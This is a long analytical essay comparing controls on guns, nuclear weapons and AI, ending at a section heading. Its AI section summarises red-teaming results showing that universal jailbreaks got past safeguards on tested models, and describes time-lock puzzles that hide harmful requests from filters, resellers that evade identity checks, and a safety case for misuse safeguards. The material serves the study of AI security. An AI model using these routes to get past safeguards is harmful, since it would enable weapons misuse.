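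The best-known near miss came on 26 September 1983, when relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. A Soviet satellite system reported missiles coming from America. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false because he thought a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and he did not report it as an attack. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov may not have prevented a war, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and their ground radars would have shown nothing.

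Human checks failed in August 2007. Airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a B-52 instead of missiles with dummy warheads, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Evans (2025), in *The Challenge*, writes that the missiles sat unguarded for a day without anybody noticing. Several people should have checked them, but the bomber's navigator looked only under the wing where the missiles had dummy warheads. The live warheads' built-in safeguards still worked, so a nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but for more than a day the Air Force did not know where six of its warheads were.

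### Sixty incidents, and no probability

Baum and colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to collect all such cases, drawing on at least ten earlier surveys as well as histories and news reports. They listed 60 incidents between 1945 and early 2018 that might have led to nuclear war, including one that did, the Second World War. They sorted the incidents into 14 scenarios, which fall into the broader groups below.

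| How a nuclear war might start | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A state deliberately escalates a war or crisis | 29 | Kennedy considers a first strike during the 1961 Berlin crisis |
| A war or crisis escalates without anyone intending it | 5 | An American ship hunts a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine, 1962 |
| Someone sets off a state's weapon without authority | 4 | The cult Aum Shinrikyo tries to buy a Russian weapon, 1992 |
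| A group builds and sets off its own weapon | 4 | Al-Qaeda seeks uranium in Sudan, 1993–94 |
| A weapon explodes by accident | 3 | Goldsboro, 1961 |
| A harmless event looks like an attack | 10 | Sunlight on clouds, 1983 |
| A warning system or its operator makes an error | 5 | A technician loads a training tape, 1979 |

Only eight of the 60 incidents involve a thief, a terrorist or someone else without authority over the weapons. Nobody got a weapon in any of the eight, and the Islamic State group spent its efforts on "red mercury", a substance that doesn't exist. But the researchers expect that they missed many incidents related to nuclear terrorism. In the largest group of incidents, governments threatened or considered nuclear attacks. Such an attack could well count as misuse, and none of the safeguards on the weapons is designed to stop a government from ordering one.

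Baum and colleagues did not estimate the probability of nuclear war because experts disagree about how close each incident came to starting a war. In one account of the 1962 submarine incident, the captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. The submarine's communications officer remembered Arkhipov calming the captain down, but said the crew was never close to firing the torpedo deliberately.

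The risk depends heavily on which version is typical. The list has 15 false alarms in about 72 years, or roughly one every five years. If one false alarm in ten leads to war, the risk from false alarms alone is about 2% a year. If it is one in a thousand, the risk is about 0.02%. The peaceful outcome of all 15 can't settle the question, because even at one in ten there was about a 21% chance of getting through them without a war. The list also has more American incidents, partly because the United States is more open about its past than other nuclear states.

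The researchers point out that deterrence should work best in only three of their 14 scenarios, those in which a state escalates on purpose, and that the other 11 all involve a mistake. This is a fair warning about relying on deterrence, but it doesn't mean that mistakes are more likely to cause a war, because the three deliberate scenarios account for nearly half of the incidents.

### Why the material is the bottleneck

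Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Almost all the rest are uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and only about 1% heavier, so a factory has to separate the two by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235. Plutonium is no easier to obtain, because a state has to make it in a nuclear reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Plants for making enriched uranium and plutonium took more than 80% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, while the laboratory that designed the bombs took about 4%.

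Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, so anyone who holds a stock of 60% uranium has done nearly all of it. If no uranium-235 is lost, removing about 988 of the other atoms from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium brings it to 60% enrichment. Removing only four more brings it to 90%, the usual level for a bomb.

Inspectors can look for this material, although police can't look for every gun. The legal basis for inspections is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends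 without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Each state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's accounts. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb in time for other governments to act. The agency sets that amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Its inspectors spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, at over 1,400 facilities (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*), or about ten days per facility.

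Checking declared material doesn't reveal a secret factory. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a large hidden bomb programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state hasn't declared. In *Eliminating Nuclear Threats* (2009), the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament urged suppliers to sell nuclear goods only to states that accept the protocol. The commission also wanted a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, which governments have still not negotiated.

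### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In 1963 Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Four states had them then, and nine have them now. Evans calls the treaty "remarkably successful" for this reason.

The treaty isn't the only reason the number of nuclear-armed countries has stayed low. Kennedy was describing a danger, and nobody knows how many of those countries would have built a bomb without the treaty. Some had no enemy that justified the cost. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea started secret weapons work but gave it up under pressure from the United States, on which both depended for their defence. So alliances have also helped keep the number down, and Evans reports that falling confidence in American protection has led to serious discussion in South Korea, and some in Japan,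 about getting their own weapons.

Five more states have nuclear weapons now than when Kennedy spoke, and China is the only one of the five that the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea signed the treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003, which the treaty allows at three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. The 2009 commission thought North Korea probably had about half a dozen devices. SIPRI now estimates that it has around 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

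### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that served Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and the names of its suppliers, took them to Pakistan in 1975 and led the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and trading companies in several countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Libya also received drawings for a bomb. In October 2003, American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

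Access control failed because of one trusted employee, and export control failed because many centrifuge parts look like ordinary industrial goods. After about six years of buying from Khan, Libya still had not enriched any uranium, by its own account. Iran had far more engineers and built thousands of centrifuges based on Khan's designs. Once designs have leaked, the scarcity of enriched uranium still stops a state that lacks the industry to produce it, but only slows one that has that industry.

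### The controls in 2026

The world has about half as many warheads as in 2009, when the international commission counted at least 23,000. The commission wanted no more than 2,000 by 2025, but there are six times that many. Most of the decline came from dismantling retired weapons, and the number available for use is now rising. It reached about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (SIPRI). Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Evans estimates that an American or Russian president would have four to eight minutes to decide on a launch.

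New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the limits while the two countries negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November he met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, and they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

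The conference held every five years to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The American delegate blamed Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear states, for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Negotiators cut calls for a successor to New START and a halt to producing fissile material before the final draft. The treaty's obligations remain in force, but states that gave up the option of a bomb in return for disarmament have less and less reason to think they got what they were promised.

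Iran is the most urgent case for the inspectors. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since, and the agency reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material from peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran denies wanting a bomb. The strikes damaged its ability to enrich more uranium, but the inspectors lost track of the uranium it had already enriched.

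### Why has there been no nuclear war since 1945?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz mainly credited the weapons themselves with preventing war between nuclear states. He argued that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker, who has so much to lose. No two nuclear states have fought an all-out war, and the United States and the Soviet Union backed away from several crises. According to Baum and colleagues, Waltz thought deterrence made the probability of nuclear war close to zero.

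A world without nuclear weapons couldn't have a nuclear war, so the benefit Waltz's side can claim over such a world is the prevention of a large conventional war. That benefit could be enormous, since the Second World War killed more than 60 million people. But Evans sees no evidence that either superpower ever wanted to start a war and held back only because of the other's bombs. He thinks memories of the Second World War could plausibly explain the peace. He also lists attacks on nuclear states by non-nuclear ones, including the Arab attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Defenders of deterrence can reply that those attackers wanted disputed territory and did not threaten the survival of Israel or Britain.

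Deterrence doesn't easily explain why nuclear states have also not used nuclear weapons on enemies that could not retaliate in kind. In 1968, American commanders studied using them at Khe Sanh in Vietnam but did not. Many scholars credit a moral taboo, though the record is mixed. McNamara gave President Johnson a practical reason, saying that nobody would recommend nuclear weapons there "because of terrain and other conditions".

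Deterrence also can't explain why the Goldsboro bomb didn't explode or why terrorists have no nuclear bomb. The possible explanations there are controls and luck. Evans calls the world's survival "sheer dumb luck", while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that no incident since 1945 has come close to nuclear war. The explanations can all be partly right, because they apply to different dangers, but they sometimes lead to opposite policies. Keeping missiles on high alert may strengthen deterrence, but it also makes a launch by mistake more likely.

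Records made during a crisis might show whether leaders held back from using nuclear weapons because they feared retaliation, thought the weapons useless or thought using them wrong. Later recollections are less reliable. President Truman said in 1952 that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but researchers have found no evidence that he issued one.

India and Pakistan fought three wars before their 1998 nuclear tests. They have fought since, in 1999 and in May 2025, but on a smaller scale than in 1971. This fits the view that nuclear weapons limit wars without preventing them, although one pair of countries is very little evidence. In 2025, India struck bases that probably had nuclear roles, so even a small war between nuclear states can be very dangerous.

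Luck is the hardest explanation to test, but it can be tested. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that it was lucky he was on duty. If he was right, most officers facing the same screen would have reported an attack. Armed forces could run unannounced drills in which crews believe the alarm is real but have no means of launching anything, and count how many report an attack. If almost none do, the outcome in 1983 owed more to training and procedure than to Petrov being on duty.

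## How far can AI systems be protected against misuse?

An AI company can test its safeguards more directly than an air force can test how its officers would respond to a false missile warning. It can pay people to attack a model and record how long they take to get dangerous help from it. Such tests show that people can get past the safeguards on almost every model, though it takes minutes on some and many hours or thousands of dollars on others.

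A developer can protect an AI model against misuse in five ways. It can leave dangerous material out of the text the model learns from. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can add filters, usually smaller AI models, that read each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. It can check who its users are and ban those who keep asking for dangerous help. And it can restrict release to organisations it trusts.

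Most of these layers work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, it loses nearly all of them.

| Layer | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Survives, though a user can train the model on the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | A user can cheaply undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | A user can switch them off |
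| Identity checks and bans | No longer apply, because users need no account |
| Restricted release | Over for good, because nobody can recall the copies |

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to repair a weakness that someone finds later. Anthropic kept that ability for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026, while reserving a version without the safeguards, Claude Mythos, for trusted organisations. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model because it was worried about their hacking abilities and about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, once the jailbreak had stopped being a threat, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions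 Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The suspension shut out every user for over two weeks, but it would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing material from the training data before training is a partial way of not producing a dangerous technology. The developer still makes the model but tries to keep it from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

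The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model, which had scored 33%. After Moonshot published the weights in early November, it could not make up for the remaining hacking ability with its own filters or bans.

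One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Removal may work better for dangerous abilities that depend on specialised facts with few other uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees early evidence that developers can remove some harmful abilities this way without losing useful ones, but its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that nobody yet knows how precise or effective the method can be in practice.

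Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also makes it less useful to honest users. A security team needs much the same knowledge as an attacker to find the holes in its own network, so a model that is worse at attacking is probably also worse at helping people defend themselves.

### What the tests have found

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. They have found one for every system whose safeguards they have tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

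The effort needed to break a model's safeguards has varied widely. AISI tested two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new method. A day's work wouldn't deter a skilled and determined attacker, but AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and many people who might misuse a model are novices.

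Developers have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) records that three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

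More capable models are not necessarily better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work the developer had done on safeguards. This supports the view that safeguards can improve, but it also means that a company in a hurry can release a very capable model with very weak safeguards.

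In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each, asking for help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. The results below come from its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

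| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The two strongest models may still be breakable despite their zeros. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), by the rule of thumb for long records without a disaster. Fable 5 had also been off the market only a month earlier because of a jailbreak. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it left some known attacks out of the test, and that an expert would find more ways past the safeguards than its headline figures suggest.

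Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, told WIRED that nobody should treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He has a point, since a model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use. AISI attaches the same warning to its own results. But FAR.AI ran the same tests on all four models, so Shah's objection doesn't explain why jailbreaks succeeded hundreds of times on two of them and never on the other two.

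Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office ran a less technical test on the four most popular chatbots of April 2026. All four refused at first, but each produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* comments that how much this result matters depends on the defences that come after the chatbot. An attacker with a plan still has to get materials and avoid the police.

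There is less evidence about the newest models. In November 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The figure is Google's own and appeared in an announcement about robots, so it may not apply to requests about weapons. Even if it did, a success rate of 1 in 200 would give an attacker an even chance of at least one successful jailbreak after about 140 independent attempts. Protection would then depend on whether Google notices and bans the attacker first.

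A user banned by one company can still try another. When several models share an ability, the protection against its misuse is about as good as that of the least protected model the user can reach. In July, that protection was worth $58, regardless of how much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on theirs.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that filters can't stop all misuse. If they are right, the claim that every safeguard can fail has been proven for at least one kind of safeguard.

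Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads each request before it reaches a language model. They make three main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would be as expensive to run and would need safeguards of its own.
- The filter has to let innocent requests through, so it can't succeed by blocking everything.
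- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are coded messages that a sender can create quickly but that nobody can open without doing a certain amount of computation.

Their proof hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish the request from an innocent one. They conclude that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a language model and a source of harmful requests to it that no filter of this kind can tell apart from the innocent ones.

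The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. People had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

They prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This proof assumes that harm is difficult to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly disadvantages some customers. They note that a filter on answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is probably easier to recognise in many of the answers that worry governments most, such as instructions for a weapon.

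Ball and colleagues infer that developers have to build good judgement into the model instead of adding it from outside. This is advice about where to put safeguards, and it gives no reason to think they are all useless.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more broadly that some harmful requests will get past any set of rules. He adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. His argument concerns statements of the form "no program shorter than *n* can print this request". A short program could search for a proof of such a statement about any request the rules forbid, then print that request. If *n* is large enough, the program is itself shorter than *n*, so finding a proof would lead it to print a request that no program of its length can print. The search must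 therefore fail, even though some statements of this kind are true.

This shows that a checker can't verify certain facts about how complex a request is, but not that it can't recognise the request as harmful. The search in the proof runs through requests that the rules already block. A checker that blocked every request would let nothing harmful through, which contradicts the broad claim. Vassilev's conclusion is probably true of any useful chatbot, but for a simpler reason he also gives, which is that language is ambiguous and there are far too many possible requests to test them all. He adds that his proofs don't give attackers a method, and that developers can make attacks harder by updating the rules whenever they discover a new attack.

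An experiment supports the theorems' conclusion, though not very strongly. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, added several kinds of filter to existing models and gave the filters increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. But the researchers identified harmful answers mainly by keywords, so some of those that remained may have been harmless answers that contained a suspicious word.

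Even a correct proof that some misuse will get past every filter would not establish how much. Suppose two companies each face 10,000 attempts at misuse a year. The first stops all but one, and the second stops half. The proof would hold for both, although the second company lets through 5,000 times as much misuse. To compare them, we need to know how hard it is to find a gap and how many people will keep looking for one.

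### A safety case with numbers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) is the most explicit attempt to answer those questions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer tries to show that releasing the model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm each year, not that misuse is impossible.

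The assessment focuses on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, who devote at least two weeks to an attempt. The developer first hires skilled testers, gives them a list of harmful requests and records how long they need to get each one answered. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves them open and adds the time the testers would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

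Experts then estimate how many novices will make an attempt each year, how long they will persist, and how much harm a success would do. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with time, both for someone without AI and for someone with an unguarded model. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a novice with an unguarded model would reach a certain chance of success after *t* months, and getting past the safeguards takes another *E* months, he now reaches it after *t* + *E* months. Many will have given up by then. The expected harm is

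attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose a novice planning an attack must spend two months getting past a model's safeguards for every month of useful help he gets from it. In three months he would get only as far as he would have in one month with an unguarded model, and in a year he would get as far as he would have in four months.

| Time before giving up | Novices per year | Chance of success without AI | With an unguarded model | With safeguards |
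|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 20 | 380 | 80 |

With safeguards, for example, the expected number of deaths is (3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.05) × 1,000 = 80. Without AI it would be 20, so releasing the guarded model adds 60 expected deaths a year, while releasing an unguarded one would add 360. If the developer has set its threshold at 100, it may release the guarded model. The safeguards prevent five-sixths of the deaths that the model would otherwise add, even though anyone in this example can get past them given enough time.

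The calculation can't determine whether 60 expected deaths a year is acceptable. Yearly risks also still compound. In this example, the chance of at least one successful attack with the guarded model is about 8% a year, or about 56% over ten years if nothing changes. Without AI, the ten-year chance would be 18%.

Clymer and colleagues allow for safeguards weakening after release. The developer they describe keeps its testers working, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. It promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

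The number of deaths depends heavily on how quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak. Suppose a universal jailbreak appears online and immediately makes the guarded model as dangerous as an unguarded one, raising the added deaths from 5 a month to 30. If the developer fixes the problem in one month, the total for the year is 11 × 5 + 30 = 85, which is still below the threshold. If the fix takes two months, the total is 110. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because attackers need time to make use of a jailbreak. In a simulation that Clymer and colleagues ran with their own example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

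### The weakest assumptions

The result depends heavily on a few very persistent people. In the example, the one novice who keeps trying for a year accounts for half of the 60 added deaths. If three of the ten novices were that persistent and four gave up after a month, the guarded model would add 120 deaths a year and fail the test. Nobody has good data on how many such people there are. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest choosing cautious values, but say that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

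They also assume that the number of attempts stays the same each year and that attempts are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold after a successful attack, which could inspire imitators, or after someone publishes a jailbreak that makes an attack look easy. A published jailbreak is also a common-cause failure, because it helps every attacker at once.

The choice of attackers also leaves out skilled groups with money, which might need much less help from the model and could spend a year getting it. Clymer and colleagues say their method suits harms that take weeks of work with the model and is hard to apply where a few answers are enough. Some cyberattacks probably need only a few answers, and a one-month deadline for repairs would be far too late to stop them.

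The safety case also depends on keeping the weights secure. In support of this premise, Clymer and colleagues write only that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and the developer could then neither repair nor withdraw the stolen copy.

The calculation also counts only the risk added by releasing the new model, compared with not releasing it. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model is already available without working safeguards. The same ten novices would be expected to kill 380 people a year whether or not the developer releases the new model, so the release would add no expected deaths and would easily pass the test. Such a safety case can justify one company's decision even when the total risk is far above anyone's threshold.

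### AI-assisted attacks in 2026, and resilience

Attackers in late 2026 looked for less protected models. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models. Others bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers, which defeats an identity check because the company sees only the reseller's account.

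The agency found that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it found no new kinds of attack. Good basic security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Installing updates promptly and protecting passwords well makes an organisation safer against every attacker, whichever AI model they use.

Because safeguards can fail, there is a case for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand the misuse they don't prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and institutions change than on those improvements.

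In the safety case, resilience reduces either the harm from each successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. If better hospitals and emergency services halved the deaths from each attack in the example, the guarded model would add 30 expected deaths a year instead of 60. More importantly, the expected deaths from an unguarded model would fall from 380 to 190, which no filter at a careful company could achieve.

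Safeguards can give defenders time for this work. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only the leading companies can produce today will later be within reach of many others. Strong safeguards on the leading models create what some researchers call an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about the ability but few attackers can use it. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four to eight months. That may be long enough to repair a widely used program, but it is very short for developing a vaccine and building the factories to make it.

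Resilience therefore seems most promising against cyberattacks, where the remedies are known and a victim can usually recover. It offers less against a weapon that could kill many people before anyone identifies it. Like every other safeguard, it also depends on fallible people. For decades, security experts have told organisations to install updates and protect their passwords, and many still don't.

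## Where does the comparison of guns, nuclear weapons and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Guns, nuclear technology and AI often appear in the same argument because people have evaded the controls on all three. But the technologies differ in ways that affect which controls are likely to work.

| | Guns | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Hunting, sport, policing, self-defence, war | Deterring attack by threatening mass destruction | Almost any work people do on a computer |
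| Number of holders | Hundreds of millions of people | Nine governments | Hundreds of millions of users, but few developers of leading models |
| Worst harm from one misuse | Dozens of deaths | A destroyed city, or a nuclear war | Unknown, possibly millions of deaths |
| Scarce input | None | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mostly for training |
| Ease of copying | One at a time, in a factory or workshop | Very hard, since each bomb needs its own material | Very easy for anyone who has the weights |
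| Whether use can be seen | Usually | Almost always | By the developer on its own computers, rarely elsewhere |
| Whether release can be reversed | Slowly and in part | Yes, though the knowledge remains | Yes on the developer's computers, no for published weights |
| Peaceful benefits | Some | Almost none from the weapons themselves | Very large |
| Who produces it | Companies and some individuals | Governments | Mostly companies |
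| Whether it can act without a user | No | No | Yes, once someone has set it a task |

### Purpose and benefits

A gun that kills someone has worked as designed, and so has a nuclear bomb that destroys a city. A safeguard on either weapon therefore can't distinguish misuse from intended use by the damage, so it usually checks who is using the weapon and whether they have permission. An AI filter has to infer the purpose of a request, and a security engineer and a criminal may type the same one. Restricting access also does more harm with AI, because people shut out of it lose help with their work and studies, whereas almost nobody has a lawful use for a nuclear bomb.

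A state that stops making nuclear weapons loses its deterrent but can keep its power stations and cancer treatments. The bombs themselves have had few peaceful uses, although the Soviet Union set off more than 100 for engineering projects, including putting out burning gas wells. With guns, a government can ban the deadliest models and let farmers keep their rifles. AI's dangerous abilities are harder to separate from its useful ones because a model that helps to design a vaccine may also help to design a pathogen. Unless developers can remove the dangerous abilities without damaging the useful ones, not producing the model also means giving up its help with vaccines.

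### Holders and harm

The number of people or governments that hold a technology affects both how well it can be safeguarded and how hard it is to eliminate. Nine governments can afford to put two officers in every launch centre and vet them thoroughly. A safeguard for hundreds of millions of people has to be cheap, and each person can be vetted for only a few minutes. Getting rid of guns would mean collecting them from homes in every country, while getting rid of nuclear weapons would require nine governments to agree, which has itself proved hard. AI has as many users as guns have owners, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Stopping the next model would therefore involve far fewer people than taking back the open-weight models that users have already downloaded.

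The deadliest shootings by one person have killed dozens of people, such as the 69 killed on a Norwegian island in 2011. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed around 100,000. A failure rate of 1 in 100 is good for a trigger lock, but nobody would accept it for the lock on a warhead. Greater harm also justifies turning away a larger number of harmless applicants. If the harm is great enough and dangerous applicants are hard to tell from harmless ones, it may justify turning everybody away, which has much the same effect as not producing the technology.

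Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI will make harm on the scale of a nuclear weapon available to as many people as can get a gun. In an essay quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), he writes that a "disturbed loner" who could carry out a school shooting, but probably not release a plague, will gain the abilities of a virologist with a PhD. Many people already have that training and hardly any have used it to kill, though the FBI concluded that an army microbiologist sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Either such knowledge isn't enough by itself, or very few of the people who have it want to do harm. AI would weaken only the second of these protections, by giving the knowledge to people nobody has selected or trained.

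### Making, copying, seeing and recalling

A government can control a technology without watching every user if making it requires a scarce input. Inspectors can account for uranium, and a thief who steals a bomb cannot copy it. Guns require nothing so rare, so gun control has to focus on buyers and owners. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, but running a copy takes far fewer, and anyone with the weights can copy them without limit. Access controls for AI therefore have to prevent the first leak. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than those on physical goods. A ban on production after a leak would prevent new models but leave the leaked one in use, without its filters.

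Police can investigate a shooting, and instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but an AI developer can't see what people do with a private copy of its model. A ban on production raises a different problem, because inspectors have to establish that no one is breaking it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a warning for AI from the negotiations in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. The difference mattered because an underground test can look like an earthquake. That August they settled for a ban on tests everywhere except underground. A data centre training a forbidden model might be even harder to identify from outside, since it would look much like one training a permitted model.

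Governments can buy back guns and dismantle nuclear weapons, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. When nobody knows how dangerous a model will be, developers therefore have a good reason to restrict access first, since they can still publish the weights later. They also have some reason not to train the model yet, especially if they can't protect the weights from theft.

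### Producers, and systems that act on their own

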